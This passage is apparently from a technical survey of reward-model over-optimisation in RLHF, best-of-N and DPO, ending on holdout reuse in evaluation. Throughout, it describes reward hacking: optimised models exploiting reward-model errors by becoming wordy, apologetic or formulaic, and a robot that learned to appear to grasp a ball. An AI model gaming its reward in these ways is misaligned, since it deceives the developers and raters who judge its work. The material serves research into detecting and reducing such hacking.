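A decisive test would collect new outcomes for texts from several points along the ascent. For reviews, the researchers could save the version after 0, 2, 5, 10 and 15 steps, decode each one, and show the versions in random order to readers who know nothing about the method. If the classifier's probability and the readers' ratings rise together, the classifier is a good guide for this search. If the ratings level off or fall while the probability keeps rising, the search has gone too far, and the ratings show roughly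 where to stop. Evaluating the final method would then require new sentences and ratings, because the first set was used to choose the stopping point.

The test should be larger than the one with 50 sentences. It would need about 2,100 independent ratings for each method to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 45.3% and 41.0%, though rating all methods on the same sentences could reduce that number. The test should also include a current language model that is simply asked to make the sentence positive. GPT-4o could write the lists of good and bad advice, so it could presumably turn one kind into the other.

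Rewritten messages to patients need a randomised trial, because readers' opinions are not enough. After clinicians have checked the texts for safety, the trial would randomly assign each patient to the original messages, the rewritten ones or a simple rewrite by a person, and measure the patients' mood at the end. It should also include the single-stage version, to test the backward step. The trial would supply the missing outcomes for edited texts, and its result would not depend on any of the classifiers.

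## Language models trained against a learned reward

The algorithm in the previous section rewrites one text at a time. Companies that build chatbots instead change the language model that writes the texts. They fit a model, called a *reward model*, to people's preferences between answers, then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

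### From comparisons to a reward model

A language model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. Developers collect thousands of such comparisons. They then take a language model, add a final layer that outputs a single number $\hat r(y)$ for an answer $y$, and train it on the comparisons. The usual assumption, named after Bradley and Terry, is that people prefer answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ with probability

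$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat r(y_1) - \hat r(y_2))}}.$$

If one answer scores 1 point higher than another, people should prefer it 73% of the time. If it scores 2 points higher, they should prefer it 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

Only differences between scores appear in the formula, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to one prompt would fit the comparisons equally well. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that the level of the scores is therefore not identifiable. This doesn't affect how one reward model ranks the answers to one prompt, but it matters when several reward models are combined, because each may have learned a different level. To address this, the paper adds a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

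Developers use the scores in two main ways. Best-of-N selection shows the user the highest-scoring of N answers and leaves the language model unchanged. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a prompt, and a training step makes those with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. After thousands of steps, its answers may look quite unlike the ones that people compared.

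### A large reward model in place of people

To find out when such a search goes too far, researchers need the true value of the answers at many points along the way, and collecting that many human ratings is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurement by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters.

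1. The gold model, which has 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), compared 100,000 pairs of answers. It always preferred the answer to which it gave the higher score.
2. The researchers fitted smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to 90,000 of these comparisons.
3. They optimised a language model against one of the smaller reward models and recorded the gold score as the search went on.

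They measured the amount of optimisation by how far the language model had moved from its starting point. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the starting model's probability of writing answer $y$ and $\pi(y)$ the new probability, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL, is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

Suppose the starting model gives each of two answers half the time. Moving to 55% and 45% gives a KL of 0.005, and moving to 60% and 40% gives 0.020. Doubling the change quadruples the KL, so Gao and colleagues used its square root, $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, as their distance.

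For best-of-N the KL follows from N alone. Let $u$ be the share of the starting model's answers that score lower than a given answer. For a random answer, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, while for the best of N its density is $N u^{N-1}$. Averaging the logarithm of that density over the winners gives

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

### The rise and fall of the true score

The gold score first rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues found that these two formulas describe it well:

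$$\begin{aligned}
\text{best-of-N:}\quad & R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),\\
\text{reinforcement learning:}\quad & R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).
\end{aligned}$$

$R$ is the gain in gold score over the starting model. The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. Roughly, $\alpha$ is the initial rate of improvement in the first formula, and $\beta$ determines how soon the improvement stops.

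With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the best-of-N curve $d - 0.25d^2$ peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta) = 2$, where the gain is 1, and returns to zero at $d = 4$.

| Candidates N | KL | Distance $d$ | Gain in true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
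| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

With these coefficients, sixteen candidates give 90% of the maximum gain. Going well past the peak reduces the gain only slightly at first, but a developer who sees only the reward model's score cannot tell that the gain is shrinking, because that score keeps rising.

The researchers chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then successfully predicted the gold score for up to 60,000. They could not find an equally good formula for the smaller reward model's own score, though that score eventually grew roughly in proportion to $d$.

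The reinforcement learning formula peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. It cannot hold very close to the starting point, because its slope there would be infinite. Reinforcement learning also moves the language model much further in KL for the same gain, partly because some of the changes have nothing to do with the reward, so KL is a poor way to compare the two methods. At equal scores from the fitted reward model, the methods look much more alike, and reinforcement learning reaches a somewhat higher peak.

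### Noise alone would not make the true score fall

Gao and colleagues considered the case where the reward model's score is the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise. Smith and Winkler's shrinkage formula would then apply, so a higher score would always mean a higher true score on average, and optimising harder would never lower the average true score.

The measured scores did get worse, so either the noise has a different shape or something else is wrong. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the comparisons. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to reward length without limit, and the search will then produce answers that are far too long. They had seen language models do this in other experiments. They interpret ordinary noise as lowering $\alpha$ and failures outside the data as accounting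 for most of $\beta$, but they did not measure the two kinds of error separately.

### Larger reward models and more comparisons

Larger reward models gave better gold scores and less over-optimisation. The best-of-N coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ hardly changed and the improvement came from a smaller $\beta$. In the best-of-N example above, halving $\beta$ would move the peak from a distance of 2 to 4 and double the maximum gain. Reaching the peak would then take 24 million candidates, so in practice best-of-N would never pass it.

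In a comparison of only two language model sizes, the larger model gained less from optimisation because its answers were better to begin with. Its gold score peaked at almost the same KL as the smaller model's, and the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score was also almost the same.

Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. More data helped beyond that, but the researchers found no simple rule for how much. Quadrupling the number of comparisons helped substantially, whereas going through the same comparisons four times made no difference.

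Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they found the highest gold score that best-of-N reached with up to 8,192 candidates. This peak grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons.

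The idea behind the rule is fairly simple. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers. Even if they revealed the true value of every one, a developer could do no better than choose the best of $2M$ answers, and the highest of many normally distributed values grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true scores and every answer suits the prompt, the gain is at most

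$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{\mathrm{KL},\ \log(1+2M)\}}.$$

So there is no point in letting the KL grow much beyond $\log M$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. If the gain is proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, collecting 300,000 comparisons instead of 600 raises it by only about 40%.

For the smallest reward model, the rule explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks and $\log M$ explained 99.0%, too small a difference to choose between them. For the larger reward models, the rule fit better than $\log M$. Both fit far better than growth proportional to $M$ or $\sqrt M$. Aouad and colleagues located each peak using the gold scores, which a developer doesn't have, and they have not yet tested the rule on human preferences.

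### What a gold model leaves out

In these experiments, the gold model's labels are correct by definition, whereas a person may pick an answer that only looks good. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to *appear* to grasp a ball. When a reward model is trained on human labels, a search against it can exploit the raters' mistakes as well as the reward model's own errors. An experiment with a gold model captures only the reward model's errors.

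The gold model and the fitted reward models also had the same architecture, so the gold model's preferences may have been easier for the small models to imitate than a person's, and the measured over-optimisation could be too low. The gold model's labels were always consistent, while people agree with each other in only about 60% to 75% of comparisons, according to Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. To imitate this disagreement, Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels at random, and over-optimisation still occurred. Aouad and colleagues drew noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the gold ranking, and the peaks still grew in much the same way.

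### Staying close to the starting model

The standard precaution in reinforcement learning is a *KL penalty*. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r(y)] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the price of moving away from the starting model. The thinking is that the reward model is most reliable for answers like those it was fitted to, and the starting model often wrote those answers.

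Gao and colleagues found that the penalty only stopped the search earlier. With or without a penalty, the gold score depended only on the KL the language model had reached. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. With a penalty, the developer must also choose $\lambda$, which is as hard as choosing when to stop.

Eisenstein and colleagues add that the penalty measures distance from the wrong model if, as is often the case, a different model wrote the answers in the comparisons. The penalty also discourages good changes along with bad ones, because it does not depend on where the reward model is wrong.

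Collecting new comparisons during training attacks the error itself. Developers can stop after a while, ask people to compare the current model's answers, fit a new reward model and carry on. If the total distance $d$ is divided equally among $k$ rounds, and each round follows the same formula as the first, the final gain is

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k).$$

With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.25$ and $d = 10$, one round would gain 4.2 and four rounds would gain 7.7. Gao and colleagues derived this but did not test it. The derivation assumes that the coefficients stay the same in every round and that the distances add across rounds.

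### Ensembles and the errors their members share

If new comparisons are too expensive, developers can fit several reward models to the existing comparisons and distrust answers on which the models disagree. Suppose five reward models each score one answer 2.1, and score another 5, 2, 2, 2 and 2. Coste and colleagues compared three ways to combine such scores.

| Rule | First answer | Second answer |
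|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| Lowest score | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 2.1 | 1.9 |

The mean still favours the second answer, because one reward model greatly overrates it, while the two cautious rules favour the first.

In their experiments, best-of-N with a single reward model over-optimised. Both cautious rules prevented this for up to 12,500 candidates, but the mean did not when the labels were noisy. At 12,500 candidates, ensembles improved the gold score by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones (the paper's abstract says 70%). Some of that advantage comes from measuring the single reward models after their scores had fallen, so the gain over their peak scores would be smaller.

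In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably reducing performance. With a single reward model, eliminating it took a weight of 0.2, which lowered the final gold score considerably.

These five reward models started from the same pretrained language model and learned from the same comparisons, differing only in the random settings of the last stage of training. To examine how much that matters, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained a language model five times from different random seeds, then used each one to train five reward models on human preferences. The 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons. On a dialogue task with mid-sized models, for instance, accuracy averaged 68.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points.

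The reward models diverged under optimisation. When two reward models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half of the time. Reward models that shared the chooser's pretraining rated its chosen answer more highly than reward models with different pretraining did, so they shared some of its mistakes. This is what D'Amour and colleagues called underspecification, and it also weakens a common check. Eisenstein and colleagues cite an experiment by Bai and colleagues (2022), who fitted two reward models to separate halves of their data, trained a language model against one and scored it with the other. The gap between the two scores grew during training, but both reward models came from base models with the same pretraining data, so the true gap may have been larger.

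Ensembles whose members had different pretraining worked better than ensembles whose members shared it, and both beat single reward models. None eliminated the problem. Summaries became too short when the language model was trained for factual accuracy and too wordy when it was trained for general quality, and the assistant overused stock formats in its answers. All five ensemble members rewarded these outputs, so there was no disagreement between them to penalise.

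Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate what correlated errors do to an average. If $J$ reward models have errors with variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$ between them, the error of their mean score has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac1J + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right).$$

If five reward models each have error variance $\sigma^2$ and their errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the error of their mean has variance $0.6\,\sigma^2$, about the same as for 1.7 independent models. With a hundred models the variance is about $0.5\,\sigma^2$, so the other 95 reduce it very little. If the errors have no heavy tails, the highest-scoring of $N$ candidate answers is overrated on average by at most $\sqrt{2v\log N}$, where $v$ is the variance of the mean's error. This leaves out any error that is the same for all answers to a prompt, since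 it can't affect the choice. Compared with a single model, five independent models would lower this limit by 55%, but five with a correlation of 0.5 lower it by only 23%, and no number of models with that correlation could lower it by more than 29%.

Studying the scores can't reveal an error that all the reward models share. Suppose five reward models all overrate apologetic answers by 2 points. Their scores would be the same if apologies really made answers 2 points better. This is an identification problem, and Afrin and Shihab prove that only outside evidence or further assumptions can solve it.

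One outside judge isn't enough to measure the error that all the reward models share, because noise in the judge's ratings looks the same as that error. Two outside judges are enough if their errors are independent of each other and of the reward models' errors. A program that checks the answer and a person who reads it might come close to meeting this condition, but two similar language models probably would not.

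### Pessimism with a single reward model

An ensemble takes a lot of compute, so some researchers try to tell from a single reward model where it is unreliable. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) does this for best-of-N. The researchers train a small second network to predict one of the lists of internal numbers that the reward model computes as it processes an answer. They train it only on typical answers from the language model, so it predicts well for familiar kinds of answers and badly for strange ones. They then subtract a multiple of the prediction error from the reward model's score and choose the answer with the highest result. Like the conservative training of design models, this lowers the estimate where data are scarce, but it leaves the reward model unchanged.

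The test questions have known answers, so accuracy here measures true outcomes rather than another model's scores. Each cell in the table gives the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

| Task | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
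| Mixed reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On school mathematics, the penalty removes most of the decline and also raises the peak. On the reasoning tasks, using the reward model alone ends with almost no correct answers, and the penalty only partly fixes this. The last column shows the results of picking the most typical answer and ignoring the reward model's score. This works best on two of the three tasks, so on those tasks using the reward model made the results worse, and no moderate penalty could have made it useful.

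The network had learned only from school mathematics, so the other two tasks also tested it on unfamiliar material. Accuracy depends heavily on the weight given to the penalty. In a separate comparison on school mathematics, accuracy at N = 512 was 72.5% with a weight of 0.2 and 81.0% with a weight of 0.8. A developer would need some questions with known answers to choose the weight.

For reinforcement learning, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ask how easily the reward model could have led a training step in the wrong direction. Let $A$ be an answer's score minus the average score of the answers to the same prompt. The step makes the answer more likely if $A$ is positive and less likely if $A$ is negative. The last layer of the reward model multiplies a list of features $h$ by a list of weights, so the smallest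 change in the weights that could reverse the sign of $A$ is

$$\Delta = \frac{|A|}{|h - \bar h|},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average feature list for that prompt. The method multiplies the answer's influence on training by $1 - \epsilon/\Delta$, where $\epsilon$ is the size of error one wants to guard against. If two answers both have $A = 0.2$, but one is at a distance of 1 from the average features and the other at a distance of 4, then $\Delta$ is 0.2 and 0.05. With $\epsilon = 0.04$, the first keeps 80% of its influence and the unusual one keeps 20%.

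The method had the highest win rate in most of the tests, which again used a gold model as the judge. It accounts for errors only in the last layer. If the features omit something people care about, changing that layer's weights would not reveal it.

### Direct preference optimisation

Over-optimisation does not require a separate reward model. *Direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, trains the language model on the comparisons in one step. It relies on the fact that the KL-penalised objective has an exact solution,

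$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{\hat r(y)/\lambda}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the score gives

$$\hat r(y) = \lambda\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \lambda\log Z.$$

This expression can replace the reward model in the Bradley–Terry formula. The unknown $Z$ is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels, and training can adjust $\pi$ directly to maximise the probability of the recorded choices. The language model now contains its own value estimate, and training fits and maximises that estimate in one operation.

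In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied DPO and two related methods on language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They consistently found over-optimisation at different limits on the KL divergence.

The formula shows one way this can happen. Suppose the starting model gives answers A, B and C with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%, and the records compare only A with B. The training objective depends on the ratio of A's probability to B's, not on the probability of C. A language model with 64%, 16% and 20% therefore fits exactly as well as one with 8%, 2% and 90%, which is useless if C is nonsense. In practice, training starts from the original model and is unlikely to move it that far, but the comparisons do not prevent a drift towards C.

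Neither more records of the same kind nor a held-out test would help here, as with the clinic's use of names and thanks. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* that validation loss is not a reliable guide to when to stop DPO training.

Their remedy is a pessimistic ensemble. They divide the comparisons into separate parts, train a language model on each with a cautious version of DPO, and give every answer a probability based on the *lowest* that any of the models assigns to it. Leaving out a correction factor, it works like this for two models:

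| Answer | First model | Second model | Lower of the two | Rescaled to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 5% | 5% | 9% |
| B | 40% | 45% | 40% | 73% |
| C | 10% | 50% | 10% | 18% |

Answer B comes out highest because both models give it a high probability, although it is neither model's most likely answer. The algorithm can draw from the last column without listing every possible answer. It samples an answer from the first model and accepts it with a probability equal to the lower of the two models' figures divided by the first model's figure. It would accept A one time in ten and always accept B and C. When the models disagree a lot, it rejects many samples and takes longer.

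Barla and colleagues prove that their method competes with any policy that the data cover well. Ordinary DPO has such a guarantee only if the data cover *all* the policies under consideration, the demanding form of overlap from the first section. The proof treats prompts and answers as entries in a finite table, so it doesn't apply directly to a neural network that generalises from one prompt to another. In experiments, the method consistently outperformed DPO on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and also did well on one with 34 billion. However, the method's members share a starting model, so mistakes inherited from that model could survive.

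### Why accuracy on comparisons is a poor guide

Developers often choose a reward model by its *accuracy*, the share of comparisons in which it gives the better answer the higher score. This can be misleading, because a reward model with high accuracy can still give its highest score to a bad answer. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to apologies. Suppose such a model ranks all ordinary answers correctly but scores a useless apology above them all, and that the language model writes such an apology once in every 200 answers. About 1% of random pairs contain an apology, so the accuracy is about 99%. With best-of-16, which returns the highest-scoring of 16 answers, the user gets an apology 8% of the time. This rises to 52% with best-of-148 and more than 99% with best-of-1,000.

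Conversely, a reward model that often confuses two nearly equal answers may have much lower accuracy yet do little harm. Accuracy weights all mistakes equally, regardless of how serious they are or how likely the search is to find them.

A reward model's accuracy on a benchmark may also not carry over to training, because benchmarks tend to contain different prompts and other models' answers. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that during training a reward model scores only the current language model's answers to the training prompts.

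*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) optimised against many reward models and reported only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the resulting language model. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) also optimised against many reward models and found a negative correlation among the top reward models on RewardBench, then the only benchmark of its kind.

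*RewardBench 2* (2025), the successor to *RewardBench*, reports that a reward model's benchmark score correlates strongly with its performance in best-of-N sampling. This is expected, because best-of-N uses only the ranking of the answers, which is what the benchmark's accuracy score measures. For reinforcement learning, the spread of the scores given to answers also matters, according to a 2025 finding by Razin and colleagues that the paper cites. A reward model that ranks answers correctly but gives them nearly equal scores provides a weak training signal. In the paper's own experiments, results also depended on whether the reward model and the language model descended from the same base model. The reward model with the top benchmark score may therefore be the wrong choice for a particular language model.

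*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) compared reward models' accuracy on RewardBench 2 with their accuracy on examples from the training prompts. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was much worse at predicting which reward model would produce the better language model, and it correlated negatively with the language model's quality. The paper also reports that answers with mediocre scores can slow training, so an error that lowers such a score could help even though it makes the reward model less accurate.

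Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that reward models with the same validation loss are equally robust to optimisation. The two results are compatible because Gao and colleagues' reward models shared an architecture and learned from the same gold model, so a lower loss probably came with fewer errors of every kind. Reward models from different developers can reach the same accuracy with very different errors.

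Reward-model benchmarks can be judged by how well they predict the results of optimisation. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which concerns the preferences of individual users, reports a much higher correlation with the results of both best-of-N and reinforcement learning than other benchmarks achieve. A developer choosing among a few reward models can also run best-of-N with each on their own prompts and ask people to rate the selected answers, which tests each model on the answers it scores highest.

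## Scoring the winner with judgments held out from the selection

When a language model judges candidate answers, a developer can reduce the noise by averaging several grades for each answer, then pick the answer with the highest average. This selection still inflates the winner's average, and the simplest remedy, as in the first section, is to grade the winner again. Shah and Li ask how well a developer can correct the inflation using only the grades already collected.

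### Choosing on two grades and checking on the third

Suppose a judge grades three equally good answers three times each, and its grades for each would average 6 in the long run.

| Answer | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 7 | 5 | 7.0 |
| B | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5.0 |
| C | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6.3 |

A developer who uses all three grades both to choose an answer and to score it picks A and reports 7, which is one point too high. If single grades have a standard deviation of 1.5, the average overstatement for three equally good answers is $0.85\times 1.5/\sqrt 3$, or about 0.7 points.

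Shah and Li's method, Holdout Best-of-N, keeps one grade out of each choice.

1. Choose on grades 1 and 2. The averages are 8, 5 and 6.5, so A wins. Its third grade is 5.
2. Choose on grades 2 and 3. The averages are 6, 5.5 and 6.5, so C wins. Its first grade is 6.
3. Choose on grades 3 and 1. The averages are 7, 4.5 and 6, so A wins. Its second grade is 7.
4. Average the three held-out grades, which gives 6.

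The result happens to be exactly right here. In general it is right on average, because no grade is used both to choose a winner and to evaluate it.

The method estimates the value of choosing an answer using two grades, while the developer may want to choose using all three. If two answers differ by one standard deviation of the noise, and the noise is normal, the developer will pick the better one 84% of the time with two grades and 89% with three. But more grades don't always help. Shah and Li give an example with true means of 0 and 0.5 and noise that is always +1 or −1. Choosing by one grade finds the better answer 75% of the time, but choosing by the average of two grades finds it only 69% of the time.

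### Why K grades cannot evaluate a choice that uses all K

Let $\mu_a$ be the judge's long-run average grade for answer $a$, and let $W_J$ be the answer with the highest average over $J$ fresh grades. The value of choosing on $J$ grades is

$$\Theta^{(J)} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mu_{W_J}\big].$$

A developer has a table $R$ with $K$ grades per answer and wants a formula $T$ that turns the table into an estimate of this value. Shah and Li prove that a formula with

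$$\mathbb{E}[T(R)] = \Theta^{(J)}$$

for all possible grade distributions exists if and only if $J < K$. They assume that the grades are independent and that the distribution of an answer's grades doesn't change from one call to the next.

The smallest case shows why. Let the judge only pass or fail an answer, and let two answers pass with probabilities $p$ and $q$. The developer grades each once, picks the one that passed, and tosses a coin if the grades agree. The value of this rule works out as

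$$\Theta^{(1)} = \frac{p+q}{2} + \frac{(p-q)^2}{2},$$

which contains $p^2$. With one grade per answer, the average of any formula is a straight-line function of $p$ when $q$ is fixed, so it cannot equal this value for every $p$. With two grades per answer it can, because two independent grades both pass with probability $p^2$. In general, $K$ grades can produce powers of $p$ up to $K$, whereas the value of choosing on $J$ grades contains $p^{J+1}$.

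The developer can remove the limit by choosing an answer using all $K$ grades, then having the judge grade that answer once more. The new grade is unbiased because it had no influence on the choice. For four answers with three grades each, this takes 13 calls to the judge, while grading every answer a fourth time would take 16. The theorem still holds because it concerns what one can compute from the original table.

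### The price of having no bias

Holdout Best-of-N is unbiased but noisy. For normally distributed grades with standard deviation $\sigma$ and $J = K-1$, Shah and Li prove that the worst-case squared error of the best unbiased estimate is proportional to $\sigma^2/\sqrt K$. If some bias is allowed, the best estimate's worst-case squared error is proportional to $\sigma^2/K$. Halving the squared error therefore takes about four times as many grades if the estimate must be unbiased, and twice as many if it can be biased.

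The extra noise arises because the grade held out in one round helps choose the winner in the others. If answer A gets a high grade by luck, that grade makes A more likely to win the other rounds, and it also raises the result of the round that holds it out if A wins there. The rounds' errors are therefore correlated, so averaging them removes less noise. The effect is strongest when the best answers are nearly equal, since one grade can then change the winner.

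For two equally good answers, Shah and Li derive the squared error exactly. Holdout Best-of-N has an error of

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma^2 (K-1)}{\pi K\sqrt{2K-3}},$$

while simply reporting the highest average has an error of $\sigma^2/K$. With $\sigma = 1$, this gives:

| Grades per answer | Holdout Best-of-N | Highest average |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.357 | 0.250 |
| 16 | 0.118 | 0.063 |
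| 64 | 0.044 | 0.016 |
| 256 | 0.018 | 0.004 |

For a single prompt with many grades per answer, the biased estimate often has the lower error. It did in seven of nine simulated settings with 16 grades per answer. Holdout Best-of-N did better in the other two, where every answer was equally good and the estimate averaged over many possible subsets of the answers, which reduces noise but not bias.

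Most evaluations average over many prompts, which changes the comparison for the same reason. With 16 grades and two equal answers per prompt, the highest average is too high by 0.14 on average. Its squared error of 0.063 consists of 0.020 from this bias and 0.043 from noise. Over $n$ prompts, the squared errors are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{highest average:}\quad & 0.020 + 0.043/n,\\
\text{Holdout Best-of-N:}\quad & 0.118/n.
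\end{aligned}$$

Holdout Best-of-N is already more accurate than the highest average with four prompts. With a hundred, its typical error is 0.03, compared with 0.14 for the highest average. If the answers differ clearly in quality, the highest average is less biased, and Holdout Best-of-N needs more prompts before it is more accurate. The bias also grows with the number of candidates, so the highest average can make best-of-16 look better than best-of-4 when all the answers are equally good. A developer comparing the two should therefore avoid using the highest average.

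A large bias is worth avoiding even for one prompt. Shah and Li simulated a rule that chooses among eight answers using one grade for each. Reporting the winning grade gave a typical error of about 0.83, when the true means lay between 0.2 and 0.8. The typical error was 0.14 when they used each of eight grades per answer in turn to choose a winner and the other seven to evaluate it.

That approach takes 64 calls to the judge. A developer who has no grades yet could instead grade each answer once and then grade only the winner seven more times, which takes 15 calls. The estimate for each prompt is less precise, with a typical error of 0.27, but the saved calls can be used on more prompts. With the same total number of calls, the 15-call design had about 20% less variance, not counting the work of generating the answers.

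All of these experiments use synthetic grades from known distributions, so they can check the formulas but not whether a real judge's grades are independent.

### Using one held-out set many times

Teams usually use held-out data more than once. Suppose a team tries 1,000 versions of a chatbot's instructions on the same 500 held-out questions and keeps the version with the highest share of correct answers. On average, that share overstates the version's accuracy on new questions, because the version was chosen for its score on these 500.

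There is a limit to how much. Let the outcomes lie between 0 and 1. For one version fixed in advance and $n$ questions, Hoeffding's inequality says that the held-out average exceeds the true one by more than $\tau$ with probability at most $e^{-2\tau^2 n}$. For $m$ versions, the chance that any of them does so is at most $m$ times as large, and $m\,e^{-2\tau^2 n}$ falls to 1 at

$$\tau = \sqrt{\frac{\log m}{2n}}.$$

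On average, the best version's score exceeds its true accuracy by at most this amount. For $m = 1{,}000$ versions and $n = 500$ questions, the limit is 0.08, so a reported 78% might mean a true accuracy of 70%. A million versions would raise the limit only to 0.12, whereas 50,000 questions would lower it to 0.008.

The calculation assumes that the team wrote all the versions before seeing any held-out results. Usually the team looks at the results and then writes the next version, which can badly inflate the held-out score. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) demonstrates this with simulated data. Each record had 10,000 variables and a label set by a coin toss, so no classifier could be expected to exceed 50% accuracy on new records. An analyst had 10,000 training records and 10,000 held-out ones. She kept the variables whose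 correlation with the label was large enough and had the same sign in both sets, then combined the 500 with the highest training correlations into a classifier. Its accuracy on the held-out records was over 63%.

Each of these 500 variables had a chance correlation of only about 0.015 with the held-out labels. Together they shifted the classifier's total by about a third of a standard deviation, which is enough to produce 63% accuracy. Small errors add up the same way in gradient ascent. If she had fixed 10,000 classifiers in advance and picked the best, its measured accuracy would have been too high by at most 2 percentage points on average.

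### A holdout set that reveals less

Dwork and colleagues' remedy, *Thresholdout*, puts an algorithm between the analyst and the held-out data. She can use the training data freely. When she wants to check a quantity such as a classifier's accuracy, the algorithm does the following.

1. It computes the average on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, to which it adds random noise, it returns the training average. The analyst learns only that the two are close.
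3. Otherwise it returns the holdout average plus random noise, and reduces a budget by one.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

With a threshold of 4 points, if a classifier scores 70% in training and 69% on the holdout set, the analyst would usually see 70%. If the holdout score were 61% instead, the analyst would see something like 61.8%. The noise makes each answer depend very little on any single held-out record, a property that privacy researchers call *differential privacy*. The analyst therefore can't learn enough about chance patterns in the holdout set to exploit them.

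In the coin-toss experiment, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting, and its answers were accurate to within about the threshold. When 20 of the variables were related to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

By the formula in the proof, the guarantee requires about 17 million held-out records to answer 1,000 questions to within 10 points with 95% confidence and a budget of ten. Dwork and colleagues say that the proof's settings are not meant for direct use, and they used less noise in the experiment. *The Generic Holdout* compares how many questions a holdout set of $n$ records can support. The number grows exponentially with $n$ if the analyst fixes the questions in advance, linearly if she adapts them freely, and quadratically if she uses the reusable holdout. In Dwork and colleagues' analysis, the quadratic limit applies to the questions that reveal overfitting, and the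 total number of questions can be much larger.

### How much reuse has mattered in practice

Image recognition offers a natural test because researchers have reported hundreds of results on the same 50,000 test images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) collected new test images for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a smaller collection. Accuracy fell on the new images, but the models that scored best on the old ones still scored best. Each point of accuracy gained on the old images corresponded to more than one point on the new ones. If researchers had been overfitting to the old images, later gains should have shrunk on the new ones.

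The new images may have been slightly harder, which complicates the comparison. Kaggle, which hosts prediction competitions, provides cleaner evidence because its organisers hold fresh test data from the same source. According to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), a study of about a hundred competitions found little sign of substantial overfitting to the test data.

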